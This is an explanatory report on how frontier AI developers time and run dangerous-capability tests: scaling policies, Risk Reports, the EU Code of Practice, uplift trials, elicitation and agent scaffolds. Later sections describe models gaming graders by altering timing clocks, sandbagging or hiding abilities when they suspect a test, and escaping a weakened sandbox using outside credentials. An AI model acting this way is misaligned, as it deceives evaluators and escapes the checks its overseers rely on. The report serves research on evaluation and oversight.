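In addition to its fourfold interval, Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published as a beta in December 2023, OpenAI would test whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, the longest compute interval of the three, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also promised an adequate safety buffer but did not specify its size. By the inequality, a sixfold interval needs a margin of at least six.

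All three companies have since moved away from these numbers. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval longest, and version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, describes such a rule in the most detail. The company first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated. The official in charge of the policy could also order comprehensive testing at any time.

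Anthropic compares each new model with the last one to go through full testing, so a second twofold improvement since that test would trigger another. If it compared each model with its immediate predecessor instead, a series of twofold improvements would never trigger a full test.

Anthropic had no metric for how much elicitation work, such as better prompts and agent scaffolds, improved a model, so it measured that work in calendar time. The six-month interval was a guess at how long such gains could safely build up between tests. Prompts and scaffolds can improve a great deal in a few weeks.

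The comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to make a convincing case that the model was far enough below each threshold, but it set no fixed margin. The case included an informal forecast of how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round. If the company couldn't make the case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. If a model was only just below a threshold, the responsible official could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This would shorten the interval between tests to fit the smaller margin.

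Google DeepMind removed the compute and time intervals for testing from its safety framework in February 2025. It committed instead to regularly testing its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Its early-warning tests have an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that could reach the danger level before the next round of tests. This is a sensible way to describe a safety margin, but the framework gives no numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether the margin is large enough for the time between tests. The September 2025 version doesn't set a compute interval either.

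OpenAI replaced its twofold interval in April 2025 with a list of events. The second version of its framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including important agents that only its own staff use. A new assessment can also follow a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a new option to fine-tune it, or an update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

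| Date | Developer | Compute interval | Other occasions for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Fourfold | Every three months |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Twofold | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Sixfold | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Fourfold | Six months of accumulated post-training gains |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | None | Regular tests, and any exceptional increase in capability |
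| April 2025 | OpenAI | None | Releases, major new agents, changes in use, surprising updates |

OpenAI's list of events that require testing handles agents better than a compute interval does, since a new agent can require testing even if no one has retrained its underlying model. The list is weaker during training because most of the events happen late in development, when the company may already have had a dangerous model for weeks.

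### What went wrong in Anthropic's first year

An advantage of fixed rules is that a company can tell when it has broken them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. In one case, it finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit and used the extra time to improve elicitation. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises by only about 2% in three days, so the delay hardly mattered.

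More seriously, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin, because it had no technique for predicting a margin with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and observations of earlier models. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Poor elicitation makes the first problem worse, because it reduces a margin that no one has measured.

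Anthropic thought the missing margin posed minimal risk because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It may well have been right about the models of 2024, but a generous margin is most valuable when improvement stops being smooth, and a developer is unlikely to know in advance when that will happen. The account is also Anthropic's assessment of its own conduct. To its credit, the company volunteered the information, and it would have had much less to report without a numerical rule.

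Anthropic responded by loosening the rules. It extended the time limit to six months because the three-month schedule had forced its teams to spend their time running evaluations instead of improving them. It also dropped the sixfold margin, explaining in the policy's change log that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the right margin with confidence. A longer interval can delay a warning, but it can still be worthwhile if it leads to better elicitation, which can bring the warning sooner. Anthropic couldn't measure either effect well enough to know whether it had gained or lost safety overall.

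### A formal model of late warnings

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model that tracks the danger of AI systems over time alongside the danger that tests reveal, and uses simulations to show how testing can fail. Tests can underestimate the danger (bias), or the developer or government can learn late that AI has crossed a threshold (lag). The two main causes the paper identifies are uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and competition between developers.

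A small bias in test results can produce a long lag. Suppose a model crosses a threshold on 1 January, and the developer tests on 1 February and 1 August and needs a month to analyse each round. With accurate tests, it would learn of the crossing on 1 March. If poor elicitation makes the tests run two months behind, they can't detect the crossing until 1 March. The February round then misses it, the August round finds it, and the developer learns of it on 1 September, six months later than with accurate tests.

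The same example suggests that when a round only just fails to produce a warning, the developer can schedule a small extra round soon afterwards instead of waiting for the next full one. Simulations like these can't measure the bias or the lag at a real company, because both depend on how well its tests detect a danger that may not have appeared yet. They do show policymakers that a rule like "if a model crosses this line, act" leads to action only once tests detect the crossing, which can be months after it happens.

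### Risk Reports instead of test intervals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the fourfold rule, which now appears only in the change log. It also dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause and introduced a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and from internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must include evidence about the models' capabilities, so Anthropic still needs to test them. But the company now publishes its analysis based on the calendar, and the policy doesn't require tests at any particular point during training.

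Anthropic said that it couldn't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It had already found tests inadequate for one threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This approach, like the Risk Reports, relied on a broader argument about risk because the tests were no longer conclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had passed this threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

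Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, so its policy has separate rules for new models. Under version 3.4, the latest published by July 2026, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A series of small improvements can also add up to a significant one and require an analysis, because the comparison is with publicly analysed models and not simply with the previous model.

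Both rules leave a lot to the company's judgement. "Significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, whereas fourfold growth in effective compute was at least something people could calculate and compare. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, not when its staff start using the model. If the company took six weeks to make that determination, it could publish its analysis ten weeks after internal use began and still follow the rule. As a partial check, Anthropic must explain any decision to use such a model internally in its next Risk Report and say whether the decision still looks reasonable.

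Version 3.4 also lets a Risk Report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so it could write a thorough report without adding very recent developments at short notice. If the next report comes six months later, the information in the current one could be about seven months old. Over seven months, effective compute grows nearly fivefold at the 15-fold yearly rate and more than sevenfold at the 30-fold rate. Both exceed the old fourfold interval, although a separate analysis of a new model could come between the two reports.

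According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used the full 30 days for its August report, which covers the period to 15 July and was published on 14 August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) commented that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. At the rates above, effective compute rises by only a quarter to a third in a month, so average growth alone doesn't justify much concern about the delay. His complaint is stronger if an unusually capable model arrives during that month.

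That is roughly what happened to METR's outside review of the February report's section on automated research, published on 8 May (METR, 2026). The revised text, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview. The August report treats the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a capability jump. The review of the older model therefore came out after Anthropic had built a much stronger one.

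The August report's discussion of a stronger internal system, Model 2, shows how hard it is to choose a trigger for testing. As thezvi recounts, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic specialised it for internal work. A company that used only general capability to decide when to test might have treated Model 2 as a routine update, despite its sharp improvement at the work most relevant to one of the company's own thresholds.

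### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Commission published a broader set of triggers in July 2025, in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

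Companies that follow the chapter fully assess a model's risks before they put it on the European market. They also run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points throughout the model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them. They can depend on time, training computation or the stage of development, as in the early company policies. They can also depend on who has access to the model, how much computation it uses when answering, and its affordances (its tools and permissions). Triggers based on answering computation and affordances are particularly useful for catching jumps in agents, because an engineer can change both in an afternoon without training anything.

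The chapter also requires a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable to leave a safety margin for capability improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and people getting around its safeguards. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Anthropic's 2023 margin dealt mainly with capability growth between tests, so the European version covers more of the ways a warning can come too late.

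Companies generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Anthropic's maximum interval between Risk Reports is also six months, and both intervals could be too long if progress accelerates. The Code doesn't specify a compute interval between tests or the size of the safety margin. A company could therefore test at every tenfold increase in effective compute while its evaluations gave only a threefold margin, and the AI Office would have to notice the mismatch.

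## How dangerous capabilities are tested before release

Even a well-timed test can miss a dangerous capability if it measures the wrong thing or brings out too little of what the model can do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a good example to follow through the testing process. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has strict safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser ones, and organisations have to apply for access. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that block risky requests, so testers can switch them off and study what the model itself can do.

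### From training snapshots to the system card

Developers can start testing during training by using snapshots, which are copies of the model's weights at one point in the run. Evaluation staff can run automated tests on a snapshot while training continues. These tests take little effort because a computer marks the answers, but they give only a partial picture of the model's capabilities. An early snapshot may also need a short round of fine-tuning before its score is informative, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

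The developer then decides how much more testing the model needs, often by comparing it with an earlier one. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the company already considers safe to release, the comparison may be enough. Anthropic used similar reasoning in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explained that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher of the company's two biological thresholds. Comparisons are quick, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that general tests can miss an improvement in a narrow area that matters for harm.

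When a comparison doesn't settle the question, the developer asks specialists what currently stops people from causing the harm, then tests whether the model removes that bottleneck. If the specialists think novices lack laboratory skills, for example, the developer can test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols. If no bottleneck seems to remain, the developer can simulate a large part of an attack in a safe form and measure how much more often people succeed with the model than without it. Companies often run several of these tests at once, and may run a human trial early to check whether the supposed bottleneck is real.

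To keep refusals from hiding an ability, developers also make a "helpful-only" version, which has had less safety training and rarely declines a request. Anthropic used such a version of Opus 5.5 to test how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. A helpful-only version also gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights, since the thief could train the refusals away.

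Tests that involve people take the longest. Specialists may need days or weeks to probe a model by hand, and a laboratory trial can last months. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to test a model and reach a decision in about a month, which left no time for a new laboratory trial of each model. Companies under pressure to release can also cut testing short. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for some evaluations, when it had previously allowed several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

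After testing, the company's leaders decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a system card. The staff who built the model have an interest in a good result, so the Forum recommends separating testing from development. Outsiders usually see the card too late to influence the decision. Critics published their detailed responses to the Mythos 5.2 card on 11 and 12 November, when customers already had the model.

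### What outside testers receive

AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. That list does not include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within the Department of Commerce. Under agreements signed in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it could get major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

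The kind of access testers get matters as much as when they get it. A tester who can only type requests into the finished product has to get past its safeguards to test its dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the British and American institutes much more, including versions without safeguards, prototypes of its classifiers, internal documentation and the classifiers' live scores for each request. The institutes used this access mainly to look for ways around the safeguards, and they found several that Anthropic then fixed.

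METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read some of the model's full written reasoning, which can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it misunderstood the instructions. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about how it trained the model. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. This gave OpenAI a say in what the public read about its own product, though it doesn't make METR's findings wrong.

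Outside testers may also study a different model from the one customers get. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Anthropic had deliberately limited the released model's gains in some research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures. METR's results may therefore overstate the released model's ability in this area. Tests that understate a model's ability are more worrying and probably more common, because a company usually keeps improving a model after it hands over an early version.

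AISI and METR can warn a developer privately and, as far as their agreements allow, tell the public later, but neither can stop a release.

### Question sets, simulated tasks and human trials

The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers. They can cover hundreds of topics in an afternoon, and a developer can run the same set on every snapshot of a model to see a trend. On one virology set, which includes questions about images as well as text, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574, compared with 0.483 for Opus 4.6 and 0.221 for human experts, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's risk tests. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview is more dangerous than a trained virologist, because question sets measure very little of a virologist's practical skill, such as growing cells, noticing that a culture looks wrong and deciding which of several possible problems to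 check first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

Agent tasks come closer to real work. The tester builds an isolated computer environment, gives the model tools and a goal, and lets it act over many steps. A program then checks the outcome, for example whether the model has retrieved a secret file from a practice network. The score depends partly on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, so careful testers report which one they used.

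In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, a model has to find software flaws that other people have already found and published. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 such flaws, and that Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Using known flaws makes the test easy to mark because the tester already has the answers. But the model may have read about some of the flaws during training, in which case the score would exaggerate its skill at finding new ones, whereas most of the other possible errors in this section would understate a model's abilities.

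In a standard uplift trial, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give the model to only one group and compare the results. Randomisation matters because volunteers who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. In some trials, participants produce only written work. In Anthropic's virology trial, participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants unexpectedly made more errors with the newer Opus model than with the older one, which suggests that a difference of about one error may be mostly chance. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is only slightly larger, at 1.3 errors.

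### Two studies of help with biology

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model a way of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers assigned them either to use leading AI models of the time or to rely on the internet alone. They chose their main measure in advance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

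AI gave no detectable benefit on that main measure, completing the whole workflow. In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6% in the internet group (about five). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, although this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

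The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no uplift, because so few people finished the workflow that even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The interval for the pooled tasks is also wide, ranging from a moderate drop in performance to a gain of more than two and a half times.

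The models in the trial were also out of date by the time the results appeared, about seven months after the midpoint of the laboratory work. At a doubling time of four months, the length of task that the leading models could complete more than tripled in that period. A laboratory trial can show whether the cheaper tests measure something real, but it is too slow to catch a jump in a new model.

Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2 dealt with a different danger. A model reaches CB-1, the company's lower biological threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns novel weapons, so the main question is whether a model can replace scarce experts or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic already treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1, and it would have learned little about CB-2 from another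 trial with novices.

The exercise therefore used teams that included experts. They worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants. Graders scored the teams' reports on several qualities, including feasibility. Anthropic reports in its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that a team of bacteriophage experts submitted the highest-rated report, but that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

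The results on speed were more striking. Graders estimated that the reports produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the reports that teams had produced with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

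These figures are informative but uncertain. The graders estimated how long the work would have taken, and the participants judged their own abilities just after a tool had helped them. People often misjudge how much time a tool has saved them. Anthropic could have checked the estimates by asking similar teams to do the same work without AI. There were also so few teams that one unusually strong group could account for much of the difference between the two models.

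The speed-up means less because the plans scored low on feasibility. A team that produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of fifteen is not much closer to a weapon. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but bad at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. For example, it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Teams also had problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model itself. This is a reason for more caution, because a better product built on the same model might produce better reports.

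### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model may have an ability and still score low if testers don't elicit it well. Besides adding tools and scaffolds, testers can work on the model itself, mainly by letting it try many times and fine-tuning it.

Repeated attempts matter because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

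1 − (1 − p)^n

| True chance of success per attempt | Chance that a test of 10 attempts finds nothing | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 2% | 82% | 87% |
| 5% | 60% | 99% |

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will usually miss the ability, but an attacker who makes a hundred will probably find it. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 failures in a row, and the result applies only to the prompt and tools used in the test.

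Repeated attempts help an attacker more when they can recognise a success. A hacker can run a hundred attempted exploits on a copy of the target and keep the one that works. Someone with a hundred biological protocols can't tell which is right without weeks of laboratory work, so a 2% success rate is much less useful to them. A sensible tester would therefore use many attempts in cybersecurity and pay more attention to the typical answer in biology.

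Fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well only when a request contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model, so a tester without the password would have judged them weak. After fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations, the models often showed their full ability again. This suggests that a tester doesn't always need to know how an ability is hidden to recover it. However, the researchers had hidden these abilities themselves, and abilities that a model had learned to hide on its own might be harder to recover.

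OpenAI tried to imitate a hostile user before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues describe fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both areas. This is much better evidence than an ordinary low score, because OpenAI was trying to make the model dangerous and had more expertise and computation than most attackers. The result can still go out of date, since anyone who has the weights can apply techniques invented years later.

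### Tests that models have outgrown

The opposite problem is saturation. When leading models get nearly everything right on a test, it can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz reviewed an earlier model and complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on general impressions instead.

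Mythos 5.2's results in cybersecurity may be an early example of the same problem. Its score on CVE Rediscovery was only 8.3 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5's, an improvement of about a tenth, but the share of flaws missed fell by more than 40%, from 18.7% to 10.4%. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser. His comment appeared in coverage of a product launch, and he was comparing Mythos 5.2 with a different model. But Anthropic had found that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it reported, so the benchmark plausibly understates the improvement by a large amount.

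Developers can respond by building harder tests, but this takes time and specialist knowledge. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's biological testing, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 was from 28 May 2026, three months before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger evaluations with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. Larger evaluations of this kind would help especially in biology, where a model can now beat experts on written tests but still fail to produce a feasible plan.

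Some models also score well by cheating. Suppose a tester asks a model to make a program run faster, and the model changes the clock that measures the program's speed. The automatic grader records a success even though the program is as slow as before. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of them robust.

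METR's time horizon estimates are sensitive to this choice because of how they are calculated. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 30% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, fails honestly in 30% and cheats in 40%.

| How the tester treats cheating | Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Time horizon |
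|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30% | Less than eight hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 50% | About eight hours |
| As success | 70% | More than eight hours |

When a model cheats on a test, testers can count the attempt as a success, count it as a failure, or leave it out, but none of these options is clearly right. Counting it as a success exaggerates how much useful work the model can do, because the model hasn't done the task. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the tester doesn't know. Leaving it out assumes that the model would have succeeded as often on those attempts as on the rest, although it may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Safety testers also have reason to examine the cheating itself, because getting around a scoring program takes some of the same skills as getting around a security system. Testers can reduce the problem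 by using scoring programs that are harder to fool, and when they can't, they should publish the results under each scoring rule.

### Models that suspect a test

A capable model may recognize that it is in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because these evaluations usually look like tests. The request is unusually neat, the computer network has no real users, and the task involves a well-known danger. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model may write that it seems to be in a test, or the awareness may appear only in its internal activity.

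Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 produced output suggesting that they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict, Help Net Security reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

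A model that infers it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, for example by refusing a harmful request or staying inside its limits. This would mainly mislead the developer about what the model will do. The model may also deliberately perform badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. That would mislead the developer about what the model can do, and could hide a capability jump completely.

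Anthropic's test of sandbox escapes shows how hard such results are to interpret. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better training may well explain most of this fall, but the rate could also fall if models got better at recognising an artificial sandbox. The model that most often suspected a test also had one of the lowest escape rates.

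To separate the two explanations, a developer needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 card provides almost no estimate of this. For Anthropic's behavioural tests, an investigator with interpretability tools, which trace a model's internal activity, reviewed each transcript. A judge then scored how strongly awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. High scores were more common for Mythos 5.2 than for earlier models, but the scores don't show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

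Researchers can measure more directly how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They could run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as ordinary work, and compare the results. They can also weaken the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so recognising tests had been making it look somewhat safer. The disguise may fail, and the intervention may change other things in the model. But either method would let developers roughly correct their results, which is more useful than knowing only that models often recognise tests.

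### Lower bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a general case against relying on evaluations. A model that builds a working exploit in a test can build exploits, but if the model fails, the testers know only that it failed with their prompts, tools and budget. An evaluation can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not the upper bound a developer needs to say the model is below a threshold. More attempts and better fine-tuning raise the lower bound but do not establish an upper bound.

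Tests also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Before a developer can write a test for a new kind of attack, a specialist has to imagine the attack, describe its steps and work out which ones the model might make easier. A model with an ability nobody expected would pass every existing test. OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company might not be testing for the abilities he expects next. Anthropic's August report lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

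The argument is correct, but tests can be useful without proving an upper bound on what could go wrong. Engineers can rarely prove one for a bridge or an aircraft either, and they still learn a lot by testing beyond normal conditions and leaving a margin. A developer can do something similar by making the test easier than the real attack and giving the tester more help than an attacker would have. If specialists with a fine-tuned, helpful-only model can't complete a simplified version of an attack, a less skilled person using the public model is unlikely to complete the full one. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations can assess some misuse risks if the testers put in enough effort.

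Extra effort by testers helps most when the danger comes from people misusing the model, because a tester can plausibly have more skill and better access than most attackers, although probably not more than a well-funded state. It helps much less when the danger comes from the model itself, because a model that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) may defeat that effort. It also doesn't address dangers that no one has imagined.

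Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss. Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse across many requests to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and keeps most customers' data for 30 days to do this. If users find an ability that the testers didn't, the company has some chance of noticing and restricting access. Monitoring does little to prevent harm that takes only a few minutes, and a developer can't monitor models whose weights it has published.

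Developers do sometimes add safeguards against dangers that their tests can't rule out. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to be below CB-2 but still added protections against the danger that CB-2 describes. Anthropic made a similar choice in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company judged the model to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards.

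Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, since its results were only modestly better than earlier models'. But he expects a later model to bring a step change, when someone finds a way around the weaknesses that now keep the feasibility scores low, and he isn't convinced that these tests will catch it in advance. He may be right, because a team's report can improve in many ways while its plan remains unworkable. The feasibility score might therefore stay near 3 until just before a model can help design something that works.

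## What agent scaffolds add to a model's dangerous capabilities

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can't run a program, open a web page or retrieve work from an earlier session. An agent scaffold makes these things possible by reading the model's output, carrying out the actions it specifies and giving the model the results.

### The loop inside a scaffold

Most scaffolds run some version of this loop:

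```
plan  = model(goal, "Write a plan.")
notes = empty

repeat until the goal is met or the budget runs out:
    action = model(goal, plan, notes, "Choose the next action.")
    result = run(action)
    check  = model(action, result, "Did this step work?")
    if check finds a mistake:
        plan = model(plan, result, "Revise the plan.")
    notes = notes + a summary of this step
```

Suppose an engineer uses this scaffold to fix a website whose login page keeps crashing. The model plans to reproduce the crash, find the faulty code, change it and run the site's tests. Its first action is a command that starts the site. The scaffold runs the command and returns the error message, and the model judges whether the step worked. Each `model(...)` line sends the same model a separate request with different instructions. Only `run(action)` affects anything outside the loop, so the engineer controls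 what the agent can do mainly by choosing which actions that line accepts.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for hours will fill it. A crude scaffold deletes the oldest text. A better one may use compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary, or let the model keep notes in files. All three methods lose some detail, so an agent may repeat an experiment it has forgotten.

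Scaffolds also differ in how they choose actions. METR (2026) uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its time horizon measurements. ReAct takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated proposal. This uses more computation on each step and is meant to reduce mistakes.

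An engineer can also run several complete attempts in parallel, or set up a team in which a lead agent divides the job among subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions and context windows. A subagent can search thousands of files and send back one paragraph, so the search takes up little of the lead agent's context window. Teams work faster than single agents, but the subagents' work may not fit together, and the lead agent may accept a subagent's mistake.

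### Why a checker makes such a difference

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The model's chance of success is

0.98^100 ≈ 13%

Now suppose the scaffold adds a checker that catches and repairs 80% of the mistakes. The rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and the chance of success becomes

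0.996^100 ≈ 67%

| Steps in the task | Success without the checker | Success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% |
| 500 | Less than 0.01% | 13% |

A checker that repairs 80% of a model's mistakes lets the model do tasks five times as long at the same success rate. In general, repairing a share r of all mistakes multiplies the task length by about 1/(1 − r), so improving the checker from 80% to 90% would double the length. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a fivefold increase equals about nine months of progress, but an engineer might write the checker in an afternoon.

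Real checkers also raise false alarms. If this one spoiled 1% of the steps the model had got right, the chance of finishing 100 steps would be only 25%. A checker that is another copy of the model may miss the same errors. The best checks come from outside the model, such as a set of software tests, or a target computer that either lets the attacker in or doesn't. Scaffolds, like repeated attempts, should therefore help more with programming and hacking than with biology.

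### From AutoGPT to a thousand agents

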